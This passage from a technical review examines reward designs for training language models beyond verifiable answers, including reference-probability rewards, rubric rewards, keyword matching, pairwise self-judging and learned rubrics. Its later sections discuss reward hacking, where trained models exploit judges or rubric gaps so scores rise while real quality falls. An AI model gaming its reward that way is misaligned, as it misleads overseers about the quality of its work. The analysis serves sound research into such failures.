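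| 4 billion, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier or slightly better, with less compute, but the conditions suited it. Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, which can be worded in fewer ways. Both exams are multiple-choice, so the single-answer assumption is nearly true. The verifier was also the one that accepted many wrong answers in the tests by Li and Aggarwal and their colleagues.

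In a separate experiment, the researchers gave VeriFree several equivalent correct answers to each mathematics problem instead of one. Scores improved slightly, which suggests that using a single reference answer lowers scores only a little when answers are short. The effect should grow with answer length. If a model gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.8, a six-token answer has a probability of about 0.26 and a 20-token answer about 0.01.

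### Several valid wordings

*RLPR* (2025) addresses the length problem by averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. One unexpected word then lowers the reward a little instead of reducing it almost to zero. But one word can reverse the meaning of an answer. Suppose the reference is "The drug does not lower blood pressure", each word is a token, and the model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and every other word 0.9. The product is about 0.005, which correctly reflects that the model would hardly ever give this answer. The average is 0.77, which looks like near agreement. The average also doesn't equal the chance of success, so the derivation behind VeriFree doesn't apply.

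Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that such rewards still teach a model to reproduce the reference's wording, which is a particular handicap in writing. Their method adds a bonus for answers that differ from the reference. With $r(y)$ for the average token probability of an answer after the model's reasoning, they define $\Delta = \max(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0)$, where $y$ is the model's own answer, and set the reward to

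$$\bar r = (1-\beta)\, r(y^*) + \beta\, \Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\Delta \le r(y^*)/\gamma\big].$$

The bonus applies only if the model's answer is slightly less probable than the reference. Huang and colleagues argue that if both answers are likely after the same reasoning, they probably mean the same thing. But the formula doesn't compare their meanings, so a wrong answer with a slightly lower probability than the reference would also get the bonus.

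They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first column averages six reasoning benchmarks, and the second averages seven tests of logic, programming and writing.

| Training method | Reasoning | Logic, code and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| VeriFree | 45.5 | 43.6 |
| RLPR | 50.0 | 37.0 |
| DARL | 51.3 | 46.5 |

General-Reasoner, which was trained with a verifier, scored 48.3 on the reasoning benchmarks, higher than VeriFree. This is contrary to the results of Zhou and colleagues, and the different base model or longer reference answers could explain the discrepancy. General-Reasoner's average on the second group is probably wrong, because five of its seven scores are identical to those of an untrained Llama model in the same table.

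DARL's lead on reasoning comes almost entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where it beat RLPR by 7 points. On the other five reasoning benchmarks, its average lead is about 0.2 points. Its lead on the second group is larger, at 9.5 points, but an ablation by Huang and colleagues casts doubt on whether the bonus caused it. They trained a version with the bonus switched off ($\beta = 0$), which should make the reward the same as RLPR's.

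| Test | RLPR | DARL without the bonus | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLogic (logic puzzles, in English) | 31.9 | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| WritingBench | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.9 |

Most of the lead over RLPR in logic and programming was there without the bonus, so something else in the training or testing must have differed. The bonus is also surprisingly small. With the default settings of $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$, it is at most 0.001, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. GRPO can magnify small differences when all the other rewards in a group are nearly equal, but without repeated runs it is hard to attribute a 5.5-point difference on HumanEval+ to such a small term.

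In the ablation, the bonus accounted for the whole gain in writing. But that gain was 3.4 points, as scored by a judge model, and the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7 on the same test. Accepting other wordings of a reference answer evidently doesn't replace training a model to write.

### Someone must already know the answer

Huang and colleagues say DARL's main limitation is that it needs reference answers, and every method here shares that limitation. A model-based verifier can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words only because its prompt includes the reference answer. VeriFree and RLPR need the reference answer because they measure its probability.

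This limits the difficulty of the questions as well as their subjects. People had already answered all of General-Reasoner's questions, and Ma and colleagues removed any that Gemini failed eight times in a row. The Principia problems had no human answers, so Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B's majority answer as the reference. That answer can be wrong, and GPT-OSS-120B is least likely to produce a majority on the problems that are hardest for it. A developer who wants to train a model to surpass the best available one has to get reference answers from another source.

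Many tasks have no reference answer. A law student can look up which statute governs a dispute, and a verifier can match a response to that answer however it is phrased. But a closing speech to a jury has no such answer, and two excellent speeches might not share a single argument.

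## Can rubrics and learned judges bring similar gains to open-ended work?

A developer who can't write down the right answer may still be able to list what a good response would do. For example, an examiner marking closing speeches could ask whether each one explains the burden of proof, stays within the evidence and deals with the weakest part of the case. With a rubric reward, a judge model marks responses against such a list, and the marks are used as the training signal. Other methods reward a response for resembling a good text, or for beating the model's other attempts. The experiments use open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Language models do most of the marking, both in training and in the final tests.

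### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training prompt its own rubric. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and a judge model gives it a mark $c_j$ of 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Training with a rubric is ordinary RLVR if the only criterion is that the answer matches the reference. Splitting quality into yes-or-no questions is meant to make the judge's work easier. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such criteria atomic because the judge decides "whether" a response does something instead of "how much".

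One of the medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150.

The table shows scores for two invented answers on a shortened version of the paper's rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no working.

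| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
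| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.4/5.3 ≈ 0.45 | 2.6/5.3 ≈ 0.49 |

Answer A recommends more than five times the safe dose but scores almost as high as answer B. In a weighted sum, points for good working can make up for a dangerous conclusion. A second version of the method, which did best overall, has the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10, so the judge can fail an answer for a single serious error.

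### Rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini used reference answers to write the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers. In the simplest baseline, the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

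Compared with that baseline, rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, varied what the judge could see.

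| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Showing the judge only a reference answer gained 7.8 points, compared with 12 for the best rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed this baseline, but its lead was 0.3 points. Combining rubrics with reference answers worked best, so much of the rubrics' value seems to come from the knowledge in those answers. The method therefore relies on reference answers more than it first appears to. Many of the prompts, like the one about bicarbonate, also have a fairly definite answer.

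Rubrics written by a model can also copy mistakes from the prompt. One science question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers could modify solubility, on a scale where the most important criteria get 5. A model that confidently explained the nonexistent word would earn the 4 points.

### Rewards from a reference text

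If a good response already exists, a program can do some of the marking without a judge. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini write reference responses, list the key points in each, and pick out short keywords for every point. During training, a program finds the keywords in the model's response and compares their order with the reference. For $M$ key points, the content reward is

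$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m))}{\max(\text{len}(K_z^m),\ \text{len}(K_y^m))},$$

where $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the keywords for point $m$ in the reference and the response. LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in the same order in both, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference has the keywords "risk", "refuse", "rule", "alternative", in that order. A response with "refuse", "risk", "alternative" has at most two keywords in the reference order, so it scores 2/4. A response that repeats all four keywords three times has a list of 12, so it scores 4/12. Counting which keywords appear would give the repetitive response full marks. When Jiang and colleagues tried that simpler count, the trained model averaged 17.8 instead of 31.1, about the same as with no content reward.

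Half of the total reward is for style, which small Python programs check by measuring features such as length and formatting. The table gives the average over five conversation and instruction-following benchmarks for models trained from the raw Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 |
| Imitation of reference responses | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| Imitation of reference responses | 100,000 | 30.5 |
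| Reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini marking with rubrics | 10,000 | 28.3 |
| Keywords and style | 10,000 | 31.1 |

The method did about as well as imitation did with ten times the data. Its lead was 0.6 points here and 1.3 with the 7-billion-parameter model, which seems too small to support the phrase "substantially outperforms" in the paper's abstract. Preparing the data cost about $21 in fees, and the checks added 0.7% to the time for each training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

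The approach suits explanations better than fiction. A model gets the highest score by resembling GPT-4o-mini. A response that makes the same point as the reference in different words gets no credit for content, and using three alternative references per prompt only partly solves this problem.

### When judging is easier than writing

People can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. Judging is easier because it only requires ranking a few existing stories, whereas writing requires searching through an enormous number of possible ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference in language models to train a model on its own judgements.

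To measure the difference, let $\bar G$ be the average quality of one story from a model, and $\bar V^{(N)}$ the average quality of the story it picks as the best of $N$ attempts. The model has a generation–verification gap if

$$\bar V^{(N)} - \bar G > 0$$

for some $N$. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models compare every pair of their own stories and select the one with the most wins. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the selected stories beat single attempts from $N = 2$ onwards. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

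The gap is more useful when the judge is more accurate. If two stories have true qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, a random pick averages 0.5, and a judge that picks the better one 70% of the time averages $0.7 \cdot 0.6 + 0.3 \cdot 0.4 = 0.54$. At 50% accuracy, the judge adds nothing. At 40%, the average is 0.48, and training on the judge's choices makes the writing worse. More comparisons average out random errors but don't correct a consistent preference for the wrong qualities.

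This test used GPT-5.2's judgments as the measure of true quality, so it shows that Qwen3 models can pick stories that GPT-5.2 judges to be good. The earlier comparison of model judges and human readers on short stories showed that readers may not agree.

### Pairwise judging and a changing rubric

For each prompt, the model in *Rubric Curriculum RL* writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight in the total reward, and the earlier ones share the other half. A story that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion, and an average of three on the older ones, gets a total reward of $0.5 \cdot 5/7 + 0.5 \cdot 3/7 \approx 0.57$.

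Motwani and colleagues tested pairwise judging and the gradual rubric separately. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Qwen3-4B on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| | All criteria at once | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Each story scored alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the pairwise comparisons. If a judge gives all eight stories 9 out of 10, the model learns nothing, just as when every attempt at a mathematics problem is right. Comparing the stories in pairs still produces winners and losers, so the model can learn from them. The gradual rubric added 4.3 points. Changing the order of the same criteria made a larger difference, with win rates ranging from 73.9% to 81.0%.

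Health advice showed the opposite pattern. Gradually adding criteria raised the HealthBench score by 13.4% when the judge scored responses separately and by 14.6% when it compared them in pairs, while using the whole rubric at once raised it by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that pairwise judging adds little there because a judge can check a criterion, such as whether a response lists every side effect, without seeing a second response. However, the 13 training criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning what this benchmark rewards.

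### Learning criteria from expert writing

Even if judging is easier than writing, model judges can be consistently wrong. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed sections from well-written academic papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write replacements. The two models then judged their own and each other's work, and preferred the machine-written version to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a rubric written by GPT-5.6, the machine-written version won every time.

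If the published sections really are better, a model trained with these judges would learn to write worse. The rubrics seem to have caused part of the problem by listing the paper's claims, methods and results. This rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things out on purpose.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to learn the rubrics from examples:

1. Collect passages by expert writers, and have a model write rival versions from the same context.
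2. Ask another model to revise the instructions for writing rubrics, so that the expert versions score higher than the rivals.
3. Train the writing model by reinforcement learning with the new rubrics.
4. Repeat with the improved writer, until the rubrics can no longer separate it from the experts.

On five held-out papers, revising the instructions raised the average score of the human sections from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7. Most of the change came from marking the model down, so the rubrics may be detecting machine writing as well as poor writing. In a further check, the learned rubrics scored the best-written human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6, middling ones 0.95 above and poorly written ones 0.37 above. A measure of quality should produce that order, but it's less clear why even poorly written papers should beat GPT-5.6.

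The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 examples from computer-science papers, using two sets of rubrics in succession and keeping a third for testing. In the table, the human authors' score is 10.

| Qwen3.5-27B | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

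After the first round, the model outscored the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell by a third on the second set and didn't change on the third. Anyone who looked only at the training rubrics would have thought the training had worked well. The second round reversed the drop and raised the score on the unused rubrics by 1.2 points, matching Claude 5.5 Opus.

One round of the same method raised the score for continuing published stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but the score for Wikipedia sections only from 2.7 to 4.0. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the training judge was too weak a grader for the Wikipedia task. The model may also have lacked the facts it needed, since it got only an article title and a section heading, and a reward for good prose doesn't supply facts such as the date of a battle.

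### Scores that rise while quality falls

The drop on the second set of rubrics is an example of reward hacking, also called over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recounts earlier work on reward models, which found that true quality rises, peaks and then declines as training continues. In September 2026 Scale Labs, part of the company where Gunjal and colleagues developed rubric rewards, reported the same problem with rubrics, where the training judge's scores keep rising even as true quality declines.

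When Motwani and colleagues trained models to write fiction using a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. These models also repeated phrases more and sometimes inserted words in other languages. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore add a new criterion at that point.

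Some changes in the writing don't affect the judge's score at all. In Li and colleagues' story experiment, the average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human originals. Adding a reward for matching simple statistics of the human text brought the average down to 19.7 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this reward, so the judge evidently did not penalize sentences for being far too long.

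*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking by comparing the training judge with three frontier models from different families. The first is that the training judge credits a response with meeting a criterion when the stronger judges say it doesn't. A better judge should help with that. The second is that the rubric leaves something out, so even strong judges using it favour responses that judges without it consider worse overall. Marking more accurately against the same rubric won't help with this.

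Scale's remedy is to leave out some criteria at random during training, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Scale Labs says this mitigates the problem with almost no overhead. It's not obvious why it should, because in a simple case the average reward for a trick stays the same. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria and a trick satisfies one of them. With the full rubric, the trick adds 1/8 to the reward every time. With a random four, it adds 1/4 half the time, which also averages 1/8. The benefit would have to come from something less direct, such as the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

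When Motwani and colleagues tried random omission in their own setting, it raised the fixed rubric's win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another creative-writing benchmark. A more optimistic paper, *Chasing the Tail*, reports that rubric rewards themselves substantially reduce over-optimisation when the criteria can distinguish excellent responses from good ones. The two views are compatible, since a rubric could be harder to exploit than a bare score and still be exploited eventually.

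### Who marked the results?

All four training methods described here depend mainly on language models to show that they worked.

| Study | Source of the reward | Main test of open-ended work | Human comparisons of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | GPT-4o-mini with physicians' rubrics | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Keyword and style checks | Mostly model judges | None |
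| Li and colleagues | A large Qwen model with learned rubrics | GPT-5.6 with learned rubrics | 38, by the researchers |
| Motwani and colleagues | The starting model, comparing pairs | GPT-5.2 and two other models | 500 pairs, by three professionals |

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing, so any weakness the trained model found in that judge would also have raised its HealthBench score. Li and colleagues used a different judge for testing, but scored the stories and Wikipedia sections with the same kind of rubrics as in training. Jiang and colleagues' results are less exposed to a bias shared by training and testing, because their reward needs no judge during training and a program marks IFEval, one of their five tests.

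*Rubric Curriculum RL* has the most convincing human test. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and original models, in random order, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently picked the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were probably responding to real differences between the stories. The win rates from the model judges ranged from 59% to 74%, so in this case they weren't greatly inflated.

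But the annotators compared the full method only with the original model. They didn't read stories from the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed that model's supposed decline, or whether they would prefer stories from the gradual rubric to those from ordinary pairwise judging.

*Aligning Autoresearch* reports blind comparisons in which its researchers preferred the trained model over its starting point by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Chance would very rarely produce such lopsided results. However, the researchers had designed the method and knew what kind of writing it rewarded, so they could have favored that writing even without knowing which model produced it.

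### Are the gains as large as in mathematics?

A win rate and an exam score aren't on the same scale, but one can convert between them roughly. Treat each exam question as a contest between the trained and original models, and settle ties with a coin toss. If accuracy rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the trained model wins

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

of the contests. R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME 2024 corresponds to a win rate of about 81%. The annotators' 70.5% corresponds to a rise of 41 points, which would be impressive on any mathematics exam.

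The conversion makes the improvement in stories look larger than it is, though. Two models tie if they both fail an exam question, but one of two mediocre stories is nearly always a little better. A model that improved every story very slightly could therefore win every comparison.

Comparing with larger models avoids some of this difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B won 12.1% of its FictionBench contests with Qwen3-8B, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* raised that to 40.0%. Its win rate against the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 1.8% to 27.9%. The small model closed much of the gap but stayed behind. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues' GRPO training took Qwen3-4B-Base well past the 8-billion-parameter model without that training on MATH-500. This comparison favours mathematics, because the mathematics model started as a raw text predictor and had more easy improvements available.

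The largest apparent gain is in story continuation, where the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, closing three-quarters of the gap to the human authors. That score put a 27-billion-parameter model ahead of every frontier model tested, the best of which scored 6.8. This lead is hard to take at face value because the test used the kind of rubrics that the model, unlike the frontier models, had trained on. None of these results yet shows a gain as large as R1-Zero's on a test as independent of the reward.

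### Does open-ended training help with checkable tasks?

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer in both directions from Qwen2.5-3B, with 10,000 training examples in every run.

| Training examples | Six mathematics tests | Five open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended prompts with reference-text rewards | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

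Open-ended training produced 64% of the mathematics gain that came from training on mathematics, and mathematics training produced 60% of the open-ended gain that came from open-ended training. Jiang and colleagues describe the first as positive transfer and say that the second "generalizes poorly", but the shares are almost the same. The shares also resemble what Yin and colleagues found when they trained raw models on chat with a reward model.

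Another experiment in the paper suggests that the quality of the reward explains little of the transfer to mathematics. Random rewards on the open-ended prompts raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 54.0 to 59.7. Reference-text rewards raised it to 60.6, and GPT-4o-mini's rubric marks only to 58.2. Qwen2.5 models had already improved with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so this looks like the same effect. With reference-text rewards, the raw 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points. Of two models already tuned to follow instructions, one gained 0.4 points and the other gained nothing.

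Transfer to science questions looks more genuine. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.6% to 85.7% with reference-text rewards and fell to 73.7% with random ones. Gunjal and colleagues' gain on GPQA Diamond also suggests transfer, although they chose science training prompts to match the benchmark's subjects.

The mixed run is the most useful result for a developer who wants both abilities. Trained on only 5,000 examples of each kind, the model matched the full mathematics run on mathematics and came within half a point of the full open-ended run on the other tasks. When an ordinary reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages were 1.5 and 2.5 points lower.
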